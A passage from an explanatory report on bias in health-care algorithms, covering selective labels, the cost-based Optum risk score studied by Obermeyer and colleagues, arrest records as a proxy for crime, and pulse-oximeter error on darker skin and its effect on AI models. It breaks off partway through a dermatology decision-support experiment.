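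A hospital often can't afford to relabel a whole training set this way, but it can start with a random sample. It needs roughly 90 people from B who have the disease to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share of B's cases its doctors record. If 10% of B's patients have the disease, the hospital would have to test about 900 of them, regardless of symptoms, and if 1% have it, about 9,000. That may be feasible for a blood test, but doctors could hardly justify catheterising hundreds of people who seem healthy. In such cases, the hospital can follow untested patients and count later heart attacks and deaths, as Schubert and colleagues did. This is cheaper, but it misses disease that causes no event during the follow-up, and some events have other causes.

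Another option is to model how the errors arise. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) estimates risk for tested and untested patients together. It uses data on how common the disease is in the whole population and assumes that doctors depart from testing by risk only for a limited set of reasons. In the worked example, a reliable survey showing 1,000 cases in B would reveal that 400 were missing from the records, but not which patients they were. The model would have to infer that from its assumptions, and if the missed patients had unusual symptoms, it could easily identify the wrong people.

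A simpler correction gives more weight to tested patients who resemble the untested ones. In the simulation by Schubert and colleagues, this failed when the weights were based only on the model's inputs, but worked when they also reflected the other information doctors used to decide whom to test. A hospital may never have recorded that information.

Some labels can never be known. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) examines predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support, nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered, and methods for filling in the missing label depend on strong assumptions.

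A developer can instead report a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) does this for error rates and differences between groups. Suppose a hospital tests 2,000 of its 10,000 patients in group B and finds 600 ill. Without assumptions about the untested patients, the true number could be from 600 to 8,600. If untested patients are no more likely to be ill than tested ones, the upper limit falls to 3,000. Including ten times as many patients, tested at the same rate, would not narrow either range as a share of the total.

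## What happens when the system predicts the wrong outcome, as cost-based health scores do?

Insurers have precise records of what they spent on each patient, but nobody has an exact figure for how ill each patient was. Developers who want to predict illness therefore often predict spending instead. Spending is then a proxy outcome, an easily recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters. If the same illness leads to less spending in one subgroup than in another, a model can predict spending correctly and still underestimate how ill the subgroup with lower spending is.

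### The score and the patients

The best-known case comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They studied a commercial score from Optum, a UnitedHealth company, that American health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes. These programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, tools of this type score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

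A large academic hospital gave Obermeyer and colleagues unusually good access to the scores, the insurance claims behind them and the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked primary-care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

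### How an accurate prediction went wrong

The score used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's total medical costs. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, the next year's costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059. A developer who checked calibration against cost would have found almost nothing wrong.

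The error arose because the link between cost and illness differed by race. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, annual spending averaged $1,801 less for Black patients. The gap was $1,144 when the researchers compared patients with the same specific conditions. Black patients had lower costs for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons why even insured patients might get less care, including poor transport, inflexible jobs, distrust of the health system and doctors' prejudice.

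Black patients still cost more overall, at $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker. But their costs were lower than expected for people that sick.

Suppose, with invented figures, that each chronic condition leads to $2,500 of spending for a white patient and $2,000 for a Black patient, and the programme accepts anyone with a predicted cost of at least $10,000. A white patient qualifies with four conditions, but a Black patient needs five. A model that isn't given patients' race can still learn much of this difference, because its inputs include past bills, which are smaller for a Black patient with four conditions than for a white patient with four. More records from Black patients would only help the model estimate the $2,000 more precisely.

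### Would representative data have helped?

Obermeyer and colleagues came close to testing whether better-matched data helps when they trained a new cost model on the hospital's own patients. Their training data matched the local population better than the national dataset Optum had used. Yet only 14.1% of the patients the new model ranked in the top 3% were Black, compared with 17.7% under Optum's score. The comparison is rough because the researchers tested their model on a third of the data, but it provides no evidence that local data helped.

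Singh and Ramamurthy (2019) provide a more direct test in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*. This government survey is designed to represent the American population outside institutions. The researchers trained a simple statistical model on one group of respondents to predict who would be in the top tenth for spending the following year, then applied it to another group. The model flagged 10.7% of white people and 6.8% of Black people. The Black people it flagged were sicker, averaging 2.6 nights in hospital that year, compared with 1.3 for the white people it flagged.

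Singh and Ramamurthy then gave some training examples more weight, so that high spending was at least as common among Black people as among white people in the weighted data. The new model flagged 11.0% of Black people and 9.9% of white people, and its balanced accuracy fell from about 73% to 71%. But flagged Black people still averaged 2.3 nights in hospital, against 1.4 for flagged white people. Reweighting largely fixed how many Black people were selected, but the model still predicted spending.

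### How much did changing the outcome help?

The 46.5% and 84% figures from the 2019 study, which often appear together, come from separate exercises. The first comes from a simulation on the hospital's data. Obermeyer and colleagues replaced white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and white patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

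The 46.5% is better read as a measure of how badly the old score matched illness than as a forecast, because no real score is likely to achieve it. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which a hospital choosing in advance wouldn't know. It also replaced white patients only with Black ones, even if a white patient below the cut-off was just as ill. When the researchers trained an actual model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its top group were Black.

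Optum, the system's developer, repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then kept the same patients, inputs and training method but replaced future cost with an index that combined predictions of health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

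This is strong evidence that the choice of outcome to predict caused most of the mismatch, because it was the main thing that changed. But the test used past records and didn't measure whether any patient received more help or became healthier.

### Which outcome suits the purpose?

Obermeyer and colleagues also trained three models on the same hospital data, each to predict a different outcome. One outcome was "avoidable costs", which are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. For each model, the table describes the 3% of patients with the highest predictions.

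| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model is best at predicting the outcome it was trained on, but none is far behind on the others, so a developer could justify any of the three on conventional measures of accuracy. Yet the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first model to the last.

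Which model to use depends on what the programme is for, so more data can't settle the choice. An insurer forecasting its budget needs to predict total cost. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies should prefer to predict avoidable cost, and one that wants to support its sickest patients has good reason to predict chronic conditions. The review *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) similarly distinguishes developers who want to reduce spending from those who use cost as a stand-in for need.

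Even an organisation that only wants to save money may choose patients poorly if it ranks them by total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care-management programmes work mainly by preventing crises that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A patient who needs expensive but unavoidable treatment would rank high on total cost, but the programme could save little on their care.

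None of the three outcomes measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme, either. Health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. That may often be true, but someone with very advanced disease might gain less from a nurse's support than someone whose diabetes is starting to get out of control.

### Diagnoses depend on access too

A count of chronic conditions measures illness better than cost does, but it includes only the conditions doctors have found. In the hospital study, Black patients were sicker than white patients but made fewer outpatient visits, 4.3 a year against 4.9, so they had fewer chances to get a diagnosis. If doctors missed more of their conditions, the true gap in illness at the 97th percentile was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions for Black patients and 3.8 for white patients. The cost-based score would then be more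 biased than the study found, and predicting condition counts instead would correct less of that bias.

The national survey has a similar warning sign. Black respondents reported slightly fewer of the listed chronic conditions than white respondents (1.8 versus 1.97), yet they rated their physical health as worse and made more emergency visits. Missed diagnoses could explain this, but so could differences in age.

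Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues give a clearer example in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023). They trained a model to predict whether a doctor had diagnosed a person with diabetes, using age, race and body mass index. Its scores underestimated the true risk of diabetes in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic people, who may see doctors less regularly.

This problem has a practical solution for diabetes, because a blood test can find the disease in people who have never been diagnosed. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2024), Coots, Linn and colleagues used a national health survey that included blood tests, and counted people as diabetic if either the test or an earlier diagnosis showed it. There is no such test for "complex health needs", so a developer has to combine several imperfect measures, much as the knee-pain researchers had to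 rely on patients' own reports.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

U.S. courts face a harder version of this problem. Judges often use risk scores when they decide whether to hold a person in jail before trial. They want to know whether the person will commit a crime, but the developers have data only on whether police arrested similar people again. An arrest depends on both what a person does and where police look for crime. Researchers in Seattle, for instance, found that concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did the same.

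More arrest records would not correct this, and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that more information about each person can make it worse. Extra inputs can be harmful when a model predicts a biased proxy, although developers usually assume they do little harm because a model will ignore useless ones.

In an invented example, two people with the same arrest record live in different areas. The average person in both areas commits six offences a year, and the number each person commits next year will be halfway between their number last year and that average.

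| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |
| Likely offences last year | 4 | 8 |
| Expected offences next year | 5 | 7 |
| Expected arrests next year | 2.5 | 1.75 |

A model that uses only the number of past arrests gives both people the same score. A model that also uses the area predicts arrests more accurately, but it ranks the person in the heavily policed area as the greater risk, even though that person will probably commit fewer offences. Testing both models on later arrests would make the extra input look like an improvement.

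Zanger-Tishler and colleagues worked out when this happens. In simpler symbols than theirs, the change in a model's squared error against the true outcome, when a developer adds an input, is

change in error = V − 2C

where V is the average squared change that the new input makes to the predictions, and C is the average covariance between the new predictions and the true outcome among people whose other inputs are the same. A positive covariance means that higher predictions go with higher true outcomes. V can't be negative, so the new input helps only if C is more than half of V. In the example, C is negative, because the predictions rise for the person who offends less. The formula assumes a model that predicts the proxy as well as its inputs allow, so it applies even with unlimited training data.

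Extra inputs generally help if the proxy differs from the true outcome only by independent random noise. Random mistakes in arrest records would therefore not cause this problem, but uneven policing can.

The researchers applied the idea to 25,918 felony cases from a large American county. They compared a model using age and past arrests with one that also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. Both were built to predict actual later arrests. Nobody knows who committed another crime, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions. The simpler model did better if, among people with the same age and arrest record, those arrested in heavily policed districts were less likely to offend again, while the larger model did better if they were sufficiently more likely to. The study therefore shows that developers can't determine from arrest data alone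 whether to include location, but it doesn't establish that courts should ignore it.

Health records allow a fuller test because they measure illness as well as cost. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer's team had released to train two models that predict cost. One used 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, and the other used only the 128 that described current health. When both models filled the same number of places in the programme, the smaller one always selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year and more Black patients.

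Removing 22 inputs thus improved the choice of patients without any new data or labels. Obermeyer and others warn in their *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, which Manski quotes in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), that a model with a biased target will be biased whatever its inputs, and they advise developers to focus on the target. But the inputs can still make the bias larger or smaller. Removing inputs is unlikely to be a full remedy, since Singh and Ramamurthy had already left past spending out of their model and it still favoured white people.

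### Criticism of the 2019 study

Optum confirmed the researchers' results but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. The company said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and the most important was the doctor's expertise.

The study had already examined what doctors did, and found that 19.2% of the patients who enrolled in the programme were Black. If the hospital had enrolled patients at random from those with similar scores, the share would have been 18.3%, and the difference could easily be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%. Doctors at this hospital therefore corrected little of the score's error, though doctors elsewhere may do better.

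Another objection is that not every commercial score has the problem. Milliman (2020), a consulting firm, tested two of its own models for Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, and found no indication of bias as the 2019 study defined it. The models rely on diagnoses, which might make them less sensitive to past spending. However, Milliman had an obvious interest in the result.

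The share of Black patients selected is also a weak measure of fairness by itself. In their review of seven health algorithms, Coots and colleagues argue that equalising selection rates can harm every group because it ignores real differences in risk. They reject several well-known complaints about bias on those grounds, but they accept the complaint about the cost-based score because Black patients were sicker at the same score, so the programme passed over people with greater needs.

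### What has happened to cost-based scores since 2019?

*Unabashed Bias* (2021), a law review article, reports that two New York State departments wrote to the algorithm's developer on the day the study appeared. According to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group, the state asked UnitedHealth to investigate and to show that the algorithm did not discriminate.

However, in written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms remained in use and that many developers still described cost predictions as measures of "health risk" or "health needs". He proposed that public insurers pay only for tools whose developers state exactly what they predict, and that independent data should confirm the tools' accuracy in each group. Obermeyer co-founded a company that offers such evaluations, but the proposal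 would address this problem directly.

Federal rules address this problem less directly. A 2024 regulation bans discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The text, as reproduced by CustomsMobile (2024), requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination. Optum's score used age and sex, so the duty would probably cover it. But if a developer removed both inputs, the score could still predict cost, and the duty to identify such tools would no longer cover it.

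It is also unclear how strictly the government will enforce the rule. Organisations had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology noted that changing priorities and a reorganisation of the health department had left the department's intentions uncertain. In June 2026, the department announced that a court had struck down a part of the wider regulation that concerned gender identity, but that the regulation's core protections remained in effect (HHS, 2026).

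Researchers have developed ways to spot a bad outcome before training a full model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, reanalyzed the cost-score data using a method called AEquity. From a sample of just 1,024 patients, balanced by race, AEquity detected a difference between Black and white patients when the outcome was total cost. In the high-risk group, it found no such difference when the outcome was chronic conditions. Having equal numbers of Black and white patients in the sample did not hide or remove the problem with cost.

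Some care programmes now use outcomes other than cost. *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* studied Medicaid patients who enrolled in 2024 and compared ranking them by predicted risk of emergency or hospital care with ranking them by how much they were likely to benefit. Ranking by likely benefit is closer to the purpose of such a programme.

The government still uses predicted spending to adjust what it pays for each person in Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover Medicare patients. Its formula, based on past claims, predicts spending from demographics and diagnoses. Medicare Advantage accounts for more than $450 billion a year, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025).

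Cost is a more defensible outcome here, since the purpose is to cover insurers' expected expenses. But Stanford FSI's *Policy Brief* points out that past spending reflects unequal access to care. If a group has received too little care, a formula that accurately predicts its low spending will give insurers too little money to provide more care. The Stanford researchers tested two corrections on data from over 4.3 million people. One builds a fairness requirement into the formula as it is fitted, and the other adjusts the payments afterwards.

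## What happens when the instrument itself reads differently, as pulse oximeters do?

A pulse oximeter, the finger clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying, can be wrong, and most studies have found larger errors in people with darker skin. An error in an instrument's readings that differs between subgroups is called measurement bias. Developers use oximeter readings both as inputs to AI systems and as labels, and the error can reach a model through either.

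### From light to a percentage

Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, changes colour when it picks up oxygen. An oximeter shines red light (660 nanometres) and infrared light (940 nanometres) through the finger. Haemoglobin with oxygen absorbs less of the red and more of the infrared than haemoglobin without it.

Skin and bone absorb light too, but by a steady amount, while the absorption by arterial blood rises and falls with the pulse. For each colour, the device divides the pulsing part of the signal by the steady part, and then takes the ratio of the two results:

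R = (pulsing red / steady red) / (pulsing infrared / steady infrared)

A higher R means less oxygen. To turn R into a percentage, manufacturers run an experiment. Healthy volunteers breathe air with progressively less oxygen while researchers draw blood from an artery and measure its saturation directly, meaning the share of haemoglobin that carries oxygen. The manufacturer fits a curve to these pairs and stores it in the device. Engineers call this step calibration, which is a different sense of the word from the agreement between predicted risks and outcomes. A common textbook approximation of the curve is

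reading = 110 − 25R

so an R of 0.6 gives a reading of 95%, and an R of 0.8 gives 90%.

In theory, skin pigment would cancel out exactly if each diode emitted light of a single wavelength. Melanin that blocked half of the red light would halve both the pulsing and the steady part, leaving their ratio the same. But the diodes in most oximeters emit a narrow band of wavelengths. Melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones, so the red light that gets through dark skin has a slightly longer average wavelength. Haemoglobin without oxygen absorbs less of that light, which makes R too low and the reading too high. *Ninety years of pulse oximetry*, a review of the technology, describes a simulation by Bierman and colleagues in which the width of the band affected the size of the bias. Dark skin also lets less light through, so the signal is weaker and the readings may be more erratic.

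### Hidden low oxygen

Laboratory researchers found the problem long before it became widely known. According to *Improving the Accuracy and Equity of Pulse Oximeters*, a group at the Severinghaus laboratory studied skin pigmentation and found that three common makes of oximeter overestimated oxygen saturation when it was low.

A study published in December 2020 by Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan brought the problem to public attention. They compared oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each reading. For readings between 92% and 96%, which many doctors would find acceptable, they counted how often the true saturation was below 88%.

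| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan hospital, January to July 2020 | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| Intensive care at 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

Hidden low oxygen was therefore about three times as common in Black patients. Adjusting the Michigan figures for age, sex and a score of heart and circulatory function barely changed them. The figures are percentages of measurements, although later accounts, such as the teaching case *The Silent Saboteur*, often give them as percentages of patients.

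These percentages also depend on how common dangerously low oxygen was in each group. If it was more common among the Black patients in these hospitals, a reading of 94% would miss it more often in them even if the oximeter was equally accurate for everyone. But the AUROC for detecting saturation below 88% was also lower in Black patients at Michigan, at 0.84 against 0.89. The AUROC doesn't depend directly on how common low oxygen is, so this suggests the readings were less informative.

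Studies in other settings found the same pattern. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* examined general wards in American veterans' hospitals and found a larger average error and more scatter in Black patients' readings. *The accuracy of pulse oximetry in measuring oxygen saturation* pooled 14 studies that grouped people by ethnicity and estimated that hospital oximeters read 1.52 percentage points too high for Black patients (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 2.09). The reviewers rated this evidence low-certainty.

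### Measuring skin tone directly

Race is a rough stand-in for skin tone, which Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured directly in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*. They measured the colour of each patient's hand with a spectrophotometer and used it to calculate the individual typology angle. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's health service had given to people with COVID-19 to use at home. The study collected 11,018 pairs of measurements from 903 patients on ventilators in 24 intensive care units, where staff were already taking arterial samples.

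At the same true saturation, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin. Even a difference this small matters because the health service had told patients to seek medical help if their reading was 94% or lower. When true saturation was 92% or less, one device still read above 94% in 62.2% of measurements on dark skin and 26.9% on light skin. Across the five devices, such errors were 2.3 to 7.1 times as common on dark skin.

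A small error can have such a large effect because it pushes many readings just over the cutoff. Suppose an oximeter's readings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the average is correct on light skin but 1.5 points too high on dark skin. Among patients whose true saturation is 92%, the reading will exceed a cutoff of 94% for 16% of those with light skin and 40% of those with dark skin.

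The usual measure of an oximeter's accuracy largely misses this. Manufacturers report the root-mean-square error:

A_RMS = √(average error² + scatter²)

In the example, A_RMS rises only from 2.0 on light skin to 2.5 on dark skin. Martin and colleagues likewise found no consistent pattern in A_RMS across skin tones, even though the rates of missed cases differed greatly.

The devices gave fewer false alarms on dark skin, as one would expect if readings are shifted upwards. They also tended to read too low when saturation was high, so at those levels the upward shift could make readings on darker skin more accurate. But the shift doesn't fully explain the difference in performance, because the AUROC for detecting low oxygen also tended to fall as skin got darker.

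The participants were much sicker than most people who use these devices at home. Critically ill patients often have poor circulation in their fingers, which can increase the error related to skin tone. The results cover five cheap portable models, not the monitors hospitals use.

### Why have some studies found little or no effect?

Martin and colleagues cite a study of 400 patients in Australia and New Zealand in which skin tone did not affect accuracy. *Performance of pulse oximeters as a function of race*, a study of one device at one hospital, used a scale of skin colour and found no trend in error as skin got darker. It describes the differences it did find as within the device's expected error and not clinically significant.

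These results deserve some weight, because oximeters vary and a particular device may have little bias. But a difference within the expected error can still matter near a cut-off, as the worked example shows. Researchers in both studies judged skin colour by eye, which makes the comparison less precise. In a laboratory study of 11 fingertip oximeters, researchers measured skin colour with a spectrophotometer and found that nine of the devices performed worse on the darkest skin.

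Most people in a hospital have normal oxygen levels, and for them an upward shift in the reading does little harm or even helps. A study can therefore find a small average error but include too few patients with low oxygen to reveal the missed cases. Even in the study by Martin and colleagues, only 16% of the blood samples had a saturation of 92% or less.

The evidence that hidden low oxygen is more common in Black patients is stronger than the evidence that it harms them more. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that patients with hidden low oxygen fairly consistently have worse outcomes, but that the research was insufficient to conclude firmly whether the harm differs between groups.

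### Sleep apnoea

People with sleep apnoea repeatedly stop breathing or breathe too shallowly during the night, and clinics grade its severity by counting these events per hour. Under a common rule, a partial reduction in airflow counts only if the oximeter also shows blood oxygen falling by at least four percentage points. Subramanian, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Sex, but Not Race, Influences OSA Diagnosis*, note that the American public insurance programmes and many other payers use only this rule, so the oximeter's readings can affect whose treatment they pay for.

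Ali Azarbarzin and colleagues at the hospital group Mass General Brigham tested the four-point criterion on data from two large American studies, the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis and the Sleep Heart Health Study. They identified breathing events by airflow, then checked how many met the criterion. Healthcare in Europe's *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that the share was 21% lower in Black than in white participants in one study and 20% lower in the other. When the researchers scored severity by heart rate response instead, they found no comparable difference.

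A loss of this size can change a diagnosis. If a fifth of a person's events aren't counted, a true rate of 6 an hour is measured as 4.8, just below the usual minimum of 5 for sleep apnoea.

For an oximeter to cause this undercount, its overestimate has to grow as oxygen falls. If oxygen falls from 96% to 91% but the device shows 96.5% and then 93%, the fall appears to be only 3.5 points and the event doesn't count. With a constant error of two points, the device would show a fall from 98% to 93%, which is still five points. A growing error is plausible, because other studies have found that overestimation on dark skin gets worse at low saturation.

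Another possible explanation is that people who start the night with more oxygen can have smaller drops even on a perfectly accurate device, because saturation near 100% changes little at first as oxygen runs down. *Disparities in objective sleep measures among individuals who have undergone polysomnographic studies* found that average saturation during sleep was 1.6 points higher in Black than in white patients after adjustment. That difference could be real, an oximeter error or some of each. The heart-rate result suggests that the breathing disturbances were similar, but it can't show whether the true falls in oxygen were too. Settling that would require drawing arterial blood throughout the night, which few people would agree to.

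Azarbarzin and colleagues also found that the heart-rate measure was associated with heart disease or death among Black participants in both studies, while the oxygen-based measures had no significant association. This supports their view that the oxygen-based score misses events that matter. The evidence would be stronger if they had shown that the two associations differed significantly.

Some studies disagree. Subramanian and colleagues compared diagnoses under the four-point rule with those under a looser rule and found that race did not influence the result. The looser rule accepts a three-point fall or a brief awakening, so it also relies partly on the oximeter, and the comparison would reveal only part of any error. In the sleep-clinic data that showed higher saturation in Black patients, the number of events per hour also did not differ meaningfully between groups.

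### What does the error do to an AI system?

The simplest automated system is a rule that raises an alert when the reading is 94% or lower. Martin and colleagues in effect tested such a rule, which missed low oxygen at least twice as often on dark skin with every device they studied. A trained model can do better or worse than this rule, depending on what its developers train it on.

Suppose that among patients for whom the oximeter in the invented example reads 94%, true saturation averages 94.0% for those with light skin and 92.5% for those with dark skin. A developer trains a model to estimate true saturation from the reading, using as many records as the model needs. The table shows what the model would learn for these patients.

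| Training data | Estimate on light skin (truth 94.0%) | Estimate on dark skin (truth 92.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the same oximeter | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Labels from blood samples, 10% of patients with dark skin, skin tone not recorded | 93.85% | 93.85% |
| Labels from blood samples, 50% of patients with dark skin, skin tone not recorded | 93.25% | 93.25% |
| Labels from blood samples, skin tone recorded | 94.0% | 92.5% |

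If the labels come from the oximeter, adding records from any group repeats its error. A test on similar records wouldn't reveal the error because the test labels contain it too, just as missed diagnoses in test labels hide label bias. The sleep study suggests how this could happen. If the oxygen-based scores are indeed too low for Black patients, and a wristband's signals differ by skin tone, then a developer who trained the wristband to predict the severity scores that ordinary sleep studies produce would teach it to count fewer events in Black users.

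If the labels come from blood samples but skin tone isn't recorded, the model fits a compromise between patients with dark and light skin. Raising the share of patients with dark skin then only shifts some of the error onto everyone else.

Better coverage does help when the records include both a blood sample and skin tone, though few developers have such data. With enough patients with dark skin, the model can learn how much to adjust the oximeter's reading, and adding more of these patients makes the adjustment more precise. Adjusting by race instead would be wrong for many individuals, because skin tone varies widely within each racial group. Azarbarzin opposes setting different diagnostic thresholds by race and argues for making the measurements accurate for everyone.

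Blood samples are also selective labels, available only for the patients doctors chose to test. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, gives the example of a Black patient whose oximeter shows 94% when the true oxygen level is 91% or lower. Nothing alerts the patient or the doctor to the error, so the doctor may not order the blood test that would reveal it.

Even a perfect correction removes only the average error, not the scatter around it. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* includes a study of 151,070 people in which the average error was +0.6 points for Black patients and −0.2 for white patients, with standard deviations of 9.1 and 6.3. For a model given only the reading, the extra scatter for Black patients is irreducible error, though a second sensor or a repeated measurement might reduce it. Researchers once suspected that breast tissue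 caused the same kind of error in women's chest X-rays.

### Would more dark-skinned volunteers fix the device?

The best argument for coverage here is that an oximeter is itself a small prediction model, trained to estimate saturation from R using volunteers' blood samples. If most of the volunteers had light skin, the resulting calibration curve suits light skin, and a lack of data caused what looks like a hardware fault.

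This is partly right, but recruiting more volunteers would not close the gap if the device still used one curve for everyone. In the invented example, the same R corresponds to a true saturation 1.5 points lower on dark skin than on light skin, so no single curve can be correct for both. The next table compares three ways of calibrating that device. A missed case is a reading above 94% when true saturation is 92%, and a false alarm is a reading of 94% or lower when true saturation is 96%.

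| Calibration curve | Missed, light skin | Missed, dark skin | False alarms, light skin | False alarms, dark skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to light-skinned volunteers | 16% | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| Fitted to equal numbers | 8% | 27% | 27% | 8% |
| Adjusted for each person's skin tone | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Fitting the curve to equal numbers of volunteers with dark and light skin lowers every reading by 0.75 points. This prevents a third of the missed cases among people with dark skin, which could save lives. But the gap in missed cases narrows by only about a quarter, and people with light skin get many more false alarms. A manufacturer could get the same result without recruiting anyone, by subtracting 0.75 from the displayed reading.

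The gap closes only in the last row, where the device can detect skin tone or its effect on the light. Engineers would need many dark-skinned volunteers to develop and check a correction based on that information. They could also address the cause directly by using a light source with a narrower band, but they would need the same volunteers to test it. Coverage at this stage is therefore probably necessary, but it has to come with a change to the device.

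### Testing rules and new devices

The rules have required very little coverage. According to Martin and colleagues, the international standard in force when they wrote required observations from only 10 people, had no requirement about skin tone, and used A_RMS as its only measure of accuracy.

The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 would go much further. It recommends testing each oximeter on at least 150 people with diverse skin tones, with 20 to 24 pairs of readings and blood samples from each person, for a total of at least 3,000 pairs. Manufacturers would assess skin tone with both the Monk scale and the individual typology angle. A device would have to meet a limit on A_RMS and also keep its average error similar across skin tones.

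Martin and colleagues think the limit on that variation may be too loose. In the saturation range they studied, a device could pass even if it read 1.5 points higher at one end of a 100-degree span of skin tone than at the other. Their comparison covered 90 degrees. If the error grew evenly with the angle, the worst of their five devices would differ by about 1.7 points over 100 degrees and narrowly fail, while one that differed by 0.6 points would pass easily. A better test might limit the difference in missed cases, which is what matters to a patient, but it would need many measurements at low saturation.

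The FDA's pulse oximeter guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor reports that finalising it is a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency will publish it if it has the resources. Guidance on AI-enabled devices is in the top tier, so the guidance for software that uses oxygen readings may be finished before the guidance for the sensor that produces them.

Meanwhile, manufacturers have begun to sell new devices. In June 2026, Medtronic announced that the FDA had cleared its Nellcor oximeter with a new processor, Nell-EQ. The company says the processor adjusts for characteristics of the patient and the sensor, and that its clinical studies included the full range of skin tones. If so, the processor could narrow the gap, but the announcement gives no error rates by skin tone. Medtronic also mentions that the international standards body has published a new version of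 its oximeter standard, as testing across defined skin-tone groups gets more attention.

Philips received clearance for a reusable clip sensor the following month. Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an A_RMS of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That overall accuracy is good, but it doesn't rule out a gap between skin tones. If a device's readings had a scatter of 1.5 points and were correct on average for light skin but 0.8 points too high for dark skin, its A_RMS would be about 1.6 in a test with equal numbers of each.

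FDA clearance doesn't settle the question either. Both products went through the 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A hospital choosing between them should ask each company for its device's average error and how often it misses low oxygen, with separate figures for dark and light skin.

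## How can a gap appear once a system is in use?

Suppose a hospital has ruled out faulty instruments, wrong labels and a badly chosen outcome, and its diagnostic software is equally accurate for subgroups A and B in tests. The two groups may still get unequal care. Doctors may make better use of the software's advice for patients in A, the clinics that serve B may differ from those where the developer tested the software, and the score that triggers an alert may suit A better than B.

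### Doctors with an equally accurate assistant

*Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (Groh, Badri and colleagues, 2024) reports an online experiment with 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors. The doctors saw photographs from a set of 364 images of 46 skin diseases, though most images showed one of eight diseases, including eczema and Lyme disease. For each photograph, a doctor entered up to three diagnoses and then saw the software's suggestion. The doctor could ignore it, add it to the list or make it the leading diagnosis.

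The software was a neural network that the researchers had fine-tuned on 31,219 images of varied skin. On the eight main diseases, it was right for 58% of the images of dark skin (types V and VI) and 56% of the images of light skin (types I to IV). The table shows how often the doctors were right on those diseases.

| | Leading diagnosis, alone | Leading diagnosis, with software | Any listed diagnosis, alone | Any listed diagnosis, with software |
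|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 27% | 36% | 37% | 60% |
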